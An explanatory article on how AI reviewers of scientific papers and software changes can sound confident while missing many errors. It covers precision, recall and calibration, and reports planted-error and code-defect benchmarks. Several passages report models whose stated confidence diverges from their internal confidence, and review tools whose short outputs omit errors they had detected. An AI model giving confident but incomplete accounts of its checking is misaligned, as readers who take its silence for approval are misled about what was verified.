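# The gap between confident tone and accuracy in long language-model output

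## What does it mean for a review to sound more certain than it is accurate?

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next fragment is. Researchers now use these models to check draft papers, and programmers use them to check code. The result is a machine review, a written assessment meant to report the problems in the document. A review can be fluent, orderly and free of hedges even if it misses much of what is wrong. Its tone is how certain and authoritative it sounds, through its wording, length and structure. Accuracy is separate from tone and has two parts that are easy to confuse.

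For example, a model might review a document that has 20 problems and return ten comments, all in the same assured tone. Nine of the comments each identify a different real problem, and the tenth marks as a problem something that was fine.

The precision of this review, the share of its comments that point to real problems, is 9/10, or 90%. Its coverage, the share of the real problems that it reports, is 9/20, or 45%, so it misses 11 problems. Most research papers call coverage "recall". *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an automatic checker for published AI papers, defines both quantities this way.

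An author who checks the ten comments will be impressed, because nine of them are correct. But checking them doesn't reveal the eleven problems the review missed. To compute the review's coverage, the author would need a list of all 20 problems, which would make the review unnecessary.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the probability or rating it gives is its stated confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Across their question sets, eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated 88% confidence on average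 and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

Averages can hide a lot, because excess confidence on some claims cancels a shortage on others. So researchers also use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into groups by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average those distances, giving larger groups more weight:

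ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of claims, nₘ is the number in group m, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the model had attached these confidences to its ten comments:

| Stated confidence | Comments | Right | Accuracy | Distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
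| 80% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.20. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so overconfidence is zero, yet the one wrong comment is among those the model said it was 100% sure of. Ten comments are far too few for a real calculation, so this example only shows the arithmetic. If all ten comments go into a single group running from 80% to 100%, the ECE drops to zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this dependence on the number of groups as a known weakness of the measure. Another weakness it lists is that where accuracy is high anyway, a model that states high confidence in everything gets a misleadingly low ECE.

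Now suppose the model states 90% confidence in each of the ten comments, and nine are right. Overconfidence and ECE are both zero, regardless of how the comments are grouped. The model is perfectly calibrated on its comments, but it has still missed 11 problems.

The formula shows why. Its sum runs over the claims that the model made, so N is 10, and the number 20 appears nowhere. The document could contain 9 problems or 900, for a coverage of 100% or 1%, and the ECE would not move. (Nor does a flat 90% help the author find the one bad comment. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, treat that as a separate property, discriminability, which they measure as the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.)

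The same difficulty arose years ago in computer vision. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a photograph and gives each box a confidence score. An object it misses gets no box, so it has no score and is left out of the calibration calculation. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) concluded that calibration with respect to recall is impossible when only the detector's outputs are available, and used precision instead. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) argues that the resulting measure ignores missed objects, which can be critical where safety is at stake. For example, a car's detector could be perfectly calibrated on the pedestrians it marks and still miss half of the pedestrians in the road.

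A review could fix this by adding a claim such as "these are probably about half of the problems". That claim would be true or false, and one could test such claims for calibration over many reviews. The review in the example doesn't include one, so readers can only infer what it implies about the rest of the document from the lack of comments there.

### What silence on a passage conveys

In *Omissive Implicature* (2016), the philosopher Eric Swanson argues that when listeners expect someone to say something and the person doesn't, the omission communicates that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. In one of his examples, everyone at a restaurant table would like hot sauce, but nobody wants to send the waiter on a special trip. The waiter asks if there is anything else, no one answers, and eventually it becomes common ground that no one wants anything.

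People expect a review to raise objections. So when a review has four comments on the introduction, six on the discussion and none on the statistics, readers naturally assume that the reviewer found no serious problems with the statistics. The implied claim is that these ten comments cover the problems worth knowing about. Swanson writes about human speakers, but because readers make the inference themselves, they will presumably make it from anything that looks like a referee's report.

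Swanson also points out that an omission does not necessarily indicate why the speaker lacked a reason. If a review doesn't mention the statistics, the model may have checked them and found them to be fine. There may instead have been a flaw too small to mention, or a serious one that the model overlooked, or the statistics may have had almost no influence on the review. A reader who takes the omission as approval is assuming the first explanation.

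That would sometimes be a sensible choice. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when people may reason "if p were true, I would have heard about it by now", as Levy (2026) recounts in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. Goldberg calls what such reasoning needs "coverage". In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list five conditions from his account. Roughly, there must be a source, it must reliably cover facts of this kind, enough time must have passed, the source must have stayed silent, and the person must be in a position to receive any report. A finished review that the author has read to the end meets four of these conditions, but its coverage, at 45%, is not reliable.

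When a review doesn't comment on a passage, its silence is some evidence that the passage is sound, but much weaker evidence than approval would be. Suppose a document has 100 passages, and 20 of them contain one problem each. Before the review, a passage picked at random has a 20% chance of containing a problem. The review comments on ten passages and is right about nine, which leaves 11 problems among the other 90. An uncommented passage therefore still has about a 12% chance of containing one. The reader has no way to sense how much weaker this evidence is than approval. Levy notes that laypeople who trust a reliable expert and laypeople who trust an unreliable one may be unable to tell which position they are in.

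A fair objection is that a short review may be a selection. A human referee who sends an editor three points has often noticed more, and nobody would assume the referee was vouching for the reference list. On this view, the ten comments are the ones that most deserve the author's time, the review was never presented as complete, and 45% is the wrong measure of it.

Levy's argument gives the objection some support, because reasoning from silence fails for minor matters. His example is a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, where the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss the claim for being absent from the news, since news outlets would never report so small a revision. Likewise, nobody should read a review's silence about commas as approval of them.

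The objection holds if the 11 missing problems are typos and badly labelled axes. If one of them is a coding error that reverses the main result, selection can't excuse the gap, because any sensible ranking would put that error in the top ten. Selection also explains the gap only if the system detected the missing problems. A system that detected all 20 and printed the most serious ones could produce the same review as a system that detected only nine, and the author can't tell which happened unless the review makes it clear.

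### Tone, stated confidence and internal probabilities

So far, "certain" has had more than one meaning. It can describe tone, which is a property of the text, or stated confidence, which is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures one part of tone, the "decisiveness" of the wording. A second language model scores the text from 0 to 1, guided by examples whose scores come from studies of how people read hedges.

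The third thing is the set of probabilities that the model computes on the way to its answer. For a multiple-choice question, the model computes a score for each answer letter. Researchers convert these scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and take the largest as the model's internal confidence. A review comment has no answer letter, so researchers average the probabilities of its words, or run the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. Terranova and colleagues caution that in free text the averaged word probabilities reflect how fluent the text is, so they measure confidence poorly.

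One of the ten comments is "The control group is too small to support the conclusion." The wording has no hedge, so its decisiveness is close to 1. If prompted for its confidence in the comment, the model might give 85%. If run ten times on the same paper, it might produce the objection in only six of the reviews. These would be three different levels of certainty about the same sentence, and none of them would establish whether the control group is too small.

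In real models, stated confidence can differ from internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 publicly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On single classification questions the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 means the two rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal states and found that the signals for accuracy and stated confidence lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so one can change while the other hardly does. Internal confidence is not necessarily a better guide to accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues warn that internal probabilities are often miscalibrated too.

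The terms used in this area can mislead. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines "faithful calibration" as the match between a model's worded certainty and its internal confidence, regardless of accuracy. A model that computes a high probability for a false comment and words it firmly is therefore perfectly faithful. Some researchers, including Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use "calibration gap" to mean the reader's confidence in an answer minus the model's own, which is narrower than the gap between tone and accuracy.

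### Where the number 20 comes from

The example gave the total number of problems. Nobody knows that total for a real document, since even a careful expert can't certify that a list of flaws is complete. Testers usually get around this by adding mistakes to a real paper and keeping a record of them. They can then calculate what share of those mistakes the review reports.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types. A language model then matched each AI review system's comments to the planted errors. In runs from June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30.

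Planting errors does not by itself measure precision, because the original papers had flaws of their own and a comment that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or a good catch. For *To Err Is Human*, people measured precision by going through every issue the checker had raised in a sample of 60 papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also ran each system on copies without planted errors, and used a panel of models and some executed code to judge what it flagged there. They planted errors at three levels of severity, from a number whose second decimal differs between abstract and body to percentages that sum to more than 100. This bears on the objection about priorities, since a reviewer that reports only the problems it thinks important might leave out the mismatched decimal but has no good reason to leave out the percentages.

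The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble natural ones. Litvak notes that the individual errors may be unlike those that authors make, or they may be realistic one by one but come in the wrong proportions. Wrong proportions alone can distort a reviewer's score. A reviewer that catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of omissions, such as an undisclosed exclusion of participants, would score 50% on a planted set split evenly between the two. On a natural document with 4 slips and 16 omissions, the same reviewer should catch about five of the 20 problems, or 26%. Litvak suggests estimating the natural mix from the catch rates (if systems catch a tenth of some type, one would assume ten times as many exist as they report), but concedes that this fails for types that no system catches.

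Software testers have had this doubt for longer. They use artificial faults, which they call "mutants", because real faults are hard to collect in quantity. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says it is still unclear whether mutants faithfully resemble real faults in deep-learning software.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly tested whether machine reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones. It gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, small hardware designs to judge as correct or buggy. On the same 42 designs, the models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 synthetic ones, so they missed real bugs about three times as often. Mahmud suggests this is because a synthetic bug changes one visible symbol, while the real ones sit in code that a program generated to look right. The "real" bugs are mostly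 mistakes made by code-writing language models, and judging a short module is much simpler than reviewing a paper. Still, the comparison is clean, and the planted errors in it made the reviewers look better at finding bugs than they are.

The bias may not always run in that direction. The models easily found Litvak's first set of errors, so he made the later ones harder, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. The resulting score of 71 out of 100 therefore depends partly on how hard he chose to make them. The score is a sound basis for comparing two systems on the same ten papers. But to use it as an estimate of the share of errors a review would catch in another paper, we would need to know how that paper's errors compare with his, and Litvak says explicitly that nobody knows this yet.

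## How many errors in scientific papers do AI reviewers find?

Three studies from 2026 planted errors in real papers and counted how many of them AI reviewers reported. The best system in each study found between 71% and 81% of the errors. Leading models given only a one-sentence request for a referee report found from 11% to 64%, depending on the model and the field.

Litvak's test is the smallest of the three, with ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used 74 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. The papers came from eight subject classes, ranging from econometrics and genomics to pure mathematics. One model (Gemini 3 Flash) wrote the errors, and a second (Claude Sonnet 4.6) rejected any that looked like typos or contradicted nothing. A typical paper had 46 errors.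 The two most expensive models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed only 24 of the papers, and the main results come from those 24.

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. They planted four types of error: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, wrong mathematics, and "general issues", which range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body. They submitted four versions of each paper for review, one clean and three with four errors each. This gave 357 errors instead of 360, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. Three judge models voted on whether each review had reported each error. One of the researchers also judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the votes, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 verdicts. In the other five,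 the panel counted an error as reported when the researcher did not, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much the score depends on the errors

The best scores were 71% on Litvak's papers, 71.6% on Nguyen's, 70.6% on the astrophysics papers and 81.1% on the machine-learning papers. The first three are probably close by coincidence, because whoever plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. They are therefore weak evidence that a good AI reviewer finds about 71% of the errors in a paper.

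An earlier benchmark shows how much that decision can change the score. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to identify the central claims of machine-learning papers and write errors that would invalidate them. To remove easy errors, they first had a fresh copy of the same model reject any it judged too obvious. Another copy then searched the altered paper, and they discarded any error it found, which removed about half of those remaining. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT 5 wrote, 632 were kept.

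The final set had 713 altered papers with one error each. The models could return up to ten suspect passages per paper, and these included the error 39.1% of the time for GPT 5, 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When only the top-ranked passage counted, GPT 5's score fell to 9%. Human annotators judged 110 of a sample of 118 errors to be valid. These were 2025 models, so age explains some of the gap between 39% and 71%, but the figures don't show how much. Discarding the errors a model can find also lowers its score. GPT 5 found 44% of the errors that had survived Gemini's filter and 31% of those that had survived its own.

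Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that writes errors may favour the kind that other models notice, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. But when they checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous, so even a perfect reviewer might have scored below 100%.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reports lower scores from a test on 115 papers that each had one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of these errors, and three others found between 15% and 21%. All four ran on openly available models much weaker than GPT-5.5, so here too it is hard to tell how much the low scores are due to the difficulty of the errors and how much to the weakness of the models.

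For these reasons, comparisons between systems on the same errors are much more informative than any single percentage.

### The model matters most

The table gives Zubeldia and colleagues' main results as percentages, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. The "short" prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the "long" prompt is 5,946 words of instructions on what to check and how. The last column shows what share of a system's criticisms of the clean copies the judges found clearly false.

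| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 8.7 / 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 1.0 / 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
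| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53.3 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37.3 / 51.1 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code, long | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

The totals carry a margin of roughly 5 to 9 points either way, and the figures for single error types often 10 or more.

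Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. An author who used only one of these leading models could not tell from a single review how it compared with the others. The three companies' models ranked in the same order in the other two studies. In Litvak's, GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors without extra reasoning and 71 with it, the best Claude model caught 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. In Nguyen's, GPT-5.5 found 71.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1%, and four cheaper models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, found between 33% and 56%.

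Litvak saw no improvement with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 of 100 errors in March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 in June. The newer model also made fewer comments, 227 compared with 310. With only 100 errors, the drop could be chance. All the models in these three studies were available by June 2026, so stronger ones released since then may find more errors.

### Instructions and tools

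Gemini gained the most from the long prompt, 25 points on astrophysics and 40 on machine learning. Claude gained 17 and 28. GPT-5.5 gained less than one point on astrophysics but 17 on machine learning.

Most of this comes from telling the model what to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that asks for checks of citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a brief example of each. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% on astrophysics, higher than with the long prompt, and 76.1% on machine learning. But the shorter prompt also produced more false alarms. On the astrophysics papers, between 17% and 27% of the criticisms were clearly false, compared with 3% to 6% with the long prompt.

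Tools help only if the model uses them. Claude Code, a programming agent running here on Claude Opus 4.7, could execute Python, open files and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors (28.8% on astrophysics) than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to check the arithmetic across the astrophysics runs and caught 91% of the numerical errors there. It never downloaded a cited paper.

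Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, has separate modules that check the mathematics with computer algebra, recompute the numbers in code, and compare the cited papers with what the text reports, instead of leaving these checks to the model. This helped it find 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Overall, though, GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt scored within two points of it in both fields. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the long prompt averaged $0.55. It also uses models from three companies, so the checking alone doesn't explain its lead over any one of them.

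Nguyen and colleagues tested a different kind of program, OpenAIReview. It splits a paper into passages and has the model check each one against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview. The cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 31% to 56%. In pure mathematics, however, GPT-5.5 found fewer errors with OpenAIReview (62%) than with the single prompt (79%).

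Two other review programs did worse than a plain prompt. The open-source program coarse, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 21% of the errors, and the commercial Reviewer3, whose underlying model is undisclosed, found 27%. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because both print only their five to ten highest-ranked comments, which lowers their scores on papers with dozens of planted errors. So some systems' short reviews do leave out errors the system found. *ProReviewer* reports direct evidence of this, since some of the errors missing from its system's final reviews were in the working log.

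Skipping minor errors doesn't explain every low score, however. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.1% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 1.7% of those in the machine-learning papers. It also missed nearly all of the blatant errors. Training on real reviews had evidently not taught it to find the errors a review should report.

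### Which errors they miss

In Litvak's study and in Zubeldia's, the reviewers did worst when the evidence of an error wasn't in the text in front of them.

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. From one paper he had removed the statement about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. Other research has examined why models have trouble noticing missing text. Omissions may be especially common in real papers, so failing to detect them could matter more in practice than it did in this test.

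Citation errors are similar, since a sentence that misreports another paper can look fine on its own. The ten systems that found a meaningful number of errors caught an average of 24% of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics, such as a reversed conclusion, and 52% of those in machine learning. Some of the machine-learning errors were easier, because anyone who knows the field would spot 14 of the 45 without opening the cited paper, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, scored about the same in both fields.

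Most of the other planted errors contradict something left in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues required this in many cases, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reversed conclusions but left in the statements supporting the original ones. A reviewer can catch such an error by comparing two passages, so these tests largely measure how well a system finds contradictions within a paper. However, a real paper can be wrong without contradicting itself.

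Even so, AI reviewers missed many contradictions. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign. The order was different when the program used the four cheaper models on all 74 papers. It then caught about 49% of the false claims and of the experimental errors, and between 49% and 68% of the changes to equations, depending on the kind. Results also varied widely by field. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 92% of the errors in econometrics but 46% in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

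More serious errors were generally easier to find, but not among the general issues in the machine-learning papers, where the reviewers caught 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The "subtle" errors in this group were typos, broken references and stray changes of notation. The "clear" ones included results that didn't match the methods and appeals to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. If the reviewers had left errors out because they were unimportant, they would have reported a smaller share of the subtle errors than of the clear ones. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* mentions an earlier example, in which GPT-4 concentrated on typographical errors in 15 short medical articles and struggled with mismatches between title and content.

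### Do different models catch different errors?

Different AI reviewers find somewhat different errors, so combining them reliably raises the number found. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. In Nguyen's test, six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3%, about 12 points more than GPT-5.5 alone. Litvak also repeated the general-purpose models' reviews three times, but the extra runs found no new errors. He didn't vary the settings that make a model's output more random.

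On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues measured how closely the errors caught by different systems matched. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that two systems caught exactly the same errors. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt was 0.27 overall and close to zero for errors in citations and numbers.

But the systems also miss many of the same errors. If the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, all 11 would have missed about 1 error in 6,500. In fact, they all missed 7 out of 100. The same calculation for Nguyen's six models gives 0.7% missed by all, against an actual 16.7%, though some of that 16.7% may be planted edits that weren't really errors. Agreement among several reviewers that a paper has no further problems is therefore much weaker evidence than it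 seems, and any estimate of missed problems from the overlap between reviews has to allow for these shared misses.

Combining reviews also means more to read. Those 11 systems produced about 3,600 comments on ten papers, presumably with many duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong.

### Are the comments right?

Most of the AI reviewers' criticisms seem to be correct. On Zubeldia's clean copies, fewer than 10% of the definite criticisms from most systems were clearly false, with either the long or the one-sentence prompt. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the main systems combined, 30% of them were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of the criticisms about general issues.

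These rates are less reliable than the coverage figures, because the judges agreed far less about whether a criticism was false than about whether a review had caught a planted error, and nobody compared their verdicts on false criticisms with a human's. The rates also leave out criticisms that the judges called ambiguous.

An AI reviewer that makes few false criticisms can still miss most of the errors in a paper. With the one-sentence prompt on astrophysics papers, 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's criticisms were clearly false, the lowest rate of any system, but it missed 63% of the planted errors. On machine learning papers, 3.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's criticisms were clearly false, and it missed 89% of the planted errors.

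User votes also cover only the comments that a review made. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users voted on individual comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A model sorted the negative votes by likely cause, and the researchers checked a sample. False positives accounted for 39% of the negative votes, nitpicks for 17% and unreasonable requests for detail for 15%. In another 22%, the comment seemed correct but the author had dismissed it.

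Only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments got any vote, so the voters may not be typical.

### How do human reviewers compare?

Human reviewers also do badly on tests like these. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a slight effect. In an earlier BMJ test with eight planted errors, the median reviewer found two and 16% found none, according to HowStuffWorks. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five.

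Comparing these numbers with 71% is too generous to the best machines, which look more than twice as thorough as a person. The errors were different, and the human reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, which don't require a full list of faults. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one scientist described unknowingly reviewing a BMJ paper with eight planted errors. The scientist had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. The test would have scored that review three out of eight at best.

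Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though. In Schroter's trial, some reviewers did not recommend rejection, so they can't have been withholding fatal flaws they had noticed. These reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomization, the error reviewers caught most often.

Journals also usually have more than one person review a paper. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66%. The real figure would be lower because people, like models, tend to notice the same errors. Even so, it is probably fairer to compare one good machine review with a small panel of humans, and the gap is then much smaller.

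None of the three 2026 studies gave the same altered papers to both people and current models, which would be a better test. The closest is Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI reviews of 70 real conference papers. On average, the two groups commented on seven of the same paragraphs per paper. The AI systems raised about 15 points that no human did, mainly on technical details and whether claims held up, while the humans raised nine that no AI system did, on matters such as novelty, scope and motivation. Nobody planted errors of the kind that only the humans raised in any of these tests, so the coverage figures don't include them.

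## How many defects in software do AI reviewers find?

In tests published in October and November 2026, the best AI reviewers found between a third and four-fifths of the known defects in software changes. Much of that variation comes from the age of the models.

Programmers usually change a shared codebase by opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes. It includes a title, a description and a "diff" showing the lines to add and delete. Other people or AI systems comment on it before someone merges it. If reviewers miss a bug, somebody may report it months later and open another pull request to fix it. Because the project keeps the whole history, researchers can then give the original change to an AI reviewer and see whether the review mentions the bug.

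This makes code a more reliable test than prose. The later fix shows that the defect was real and that somebody thought it worth repairing, so artificial errors are less of a concern than they were with the errors planted in scientific papers. The history records only the defects that someone eventually noticed, so the coverage figures below are shares of known defects.

### Useful comments and missed defects

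*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, each paired with the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded the problems that a more careful review could not have prevented, such as requests for new features. For the rest, the researchers used "git blame", a command that shows which earlier change last touched each line, to trace the repaired lines back to the pull request they came from. They kept only the problems that led to exactly one pull request, which left 174 cases, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

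They scored each reviewer in two ways:

Detection rate = cases where at least one comment identifies the known defect / all cases

Usefulness rate = comments that identify the known defect or make another valid point / all comments

The table gives both as percentages, averaged over three judge models. The figure after each arrow is for a second setup, in which the model gets its own review back and is told to find what it missed.

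| Reviewer | Known defects detected | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9 → 33.0 | 86.2 → 89.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4 → 33.7 | 69.0 → 72.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0 → 21.6 | 64.5 → 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1 → 13.4 | 53.3 → 61.2 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1 | 78.0 |

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, missed 92% of the known defects, though 78% of its comments were useful.

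Both can easily be true. Suppose a tool reviews 100 pull requests, each with one known defect, and writes two comments on each. Of the 200 comments, 8 identify a known defect (each in a different pull request), 148 make some other valid point, and 44 are wrong or pointless. The usefulness rate is 156/200, or 78%, and the detection rate is 8/100, or 8%. Like precision, the usefulness rate does not measure missed defects. If the tool had missed all 100 defects and its other comments were unchanged, at least 74% of its comments would still have been useful.

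The 78% usefulness rate is much less certain than the 8.1% detection rate. Of the same Gemini Code Assist comments, GPT-5.4 rated 98.1% useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 77.7% useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 58.1% useful, while their detection rates all fell between 7.5% and 8.6%. The usefulness rate also depends on the instructions. The main prompt told the judges to call a comment noise only if it felt really annoying or unhelpful. When the researchers switched to a prompt that was meant to be lenient, DeepSeek's usefulness rate for GPT-5.2's single-pass comments dropped from 77.8% to 15.4%. Three expert developers also labelled 60 comments, and any two of them agreed on only 48% to 75% of the labels. People and models agree much less on whether a comment is useful than on whether it describes a particular bug.

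### Stronger models find more

A detection rate of one-third no longer describes the best systems. The best two reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 ran on models from 2025, and none of the reviewers ran code or used tools, with the possible exception of Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google does not disclose.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues gave newer models the whole repository and let them search it and run code. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug was merged and fixed later. An AI reviewer got credit if one of its top five comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those that had been merged, for an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released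 about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%.

The escaped bugs are the fairer comparison with CR-Bench-v2 because both sets were built by tracing later fixes back to their source. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench and 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 when it got a second pass. The setups differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the gap between 33% and 64% comes more from the choice of model than from the choice of test.

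A perfect score on CR-Bench-v2 may also be impossible. Git blame finds the change that last touched a line, which may only have tidied up code that was already broken. CRBugBench traced bugs in a similar way, then used a model to check whether the blamed lines had introduced them, which cut 1,168 candidate pairs to 736. CR-Bench-v2 has no such check. Its rule about a single pull request should remove some bad matches, but some of its 174 review tasks probably require finding a bug that isn't in the change.

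CRBugBench also reports that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and humans plus Opus 5 catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from filling half the benchmark with bugs that humans had caught, so it doesn't measure human skill. The researchers did, however, find roughly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs when they collected them. The 82.1% is the average of 100% on the bugs humans caught and Opus 5's 64.2% on the bugs they missed.

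AI reviewers probably won't reach the 71.9% on a company's own code. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further pull requests from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and a reviewer had to know the rest of the codebase to see the others. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop.

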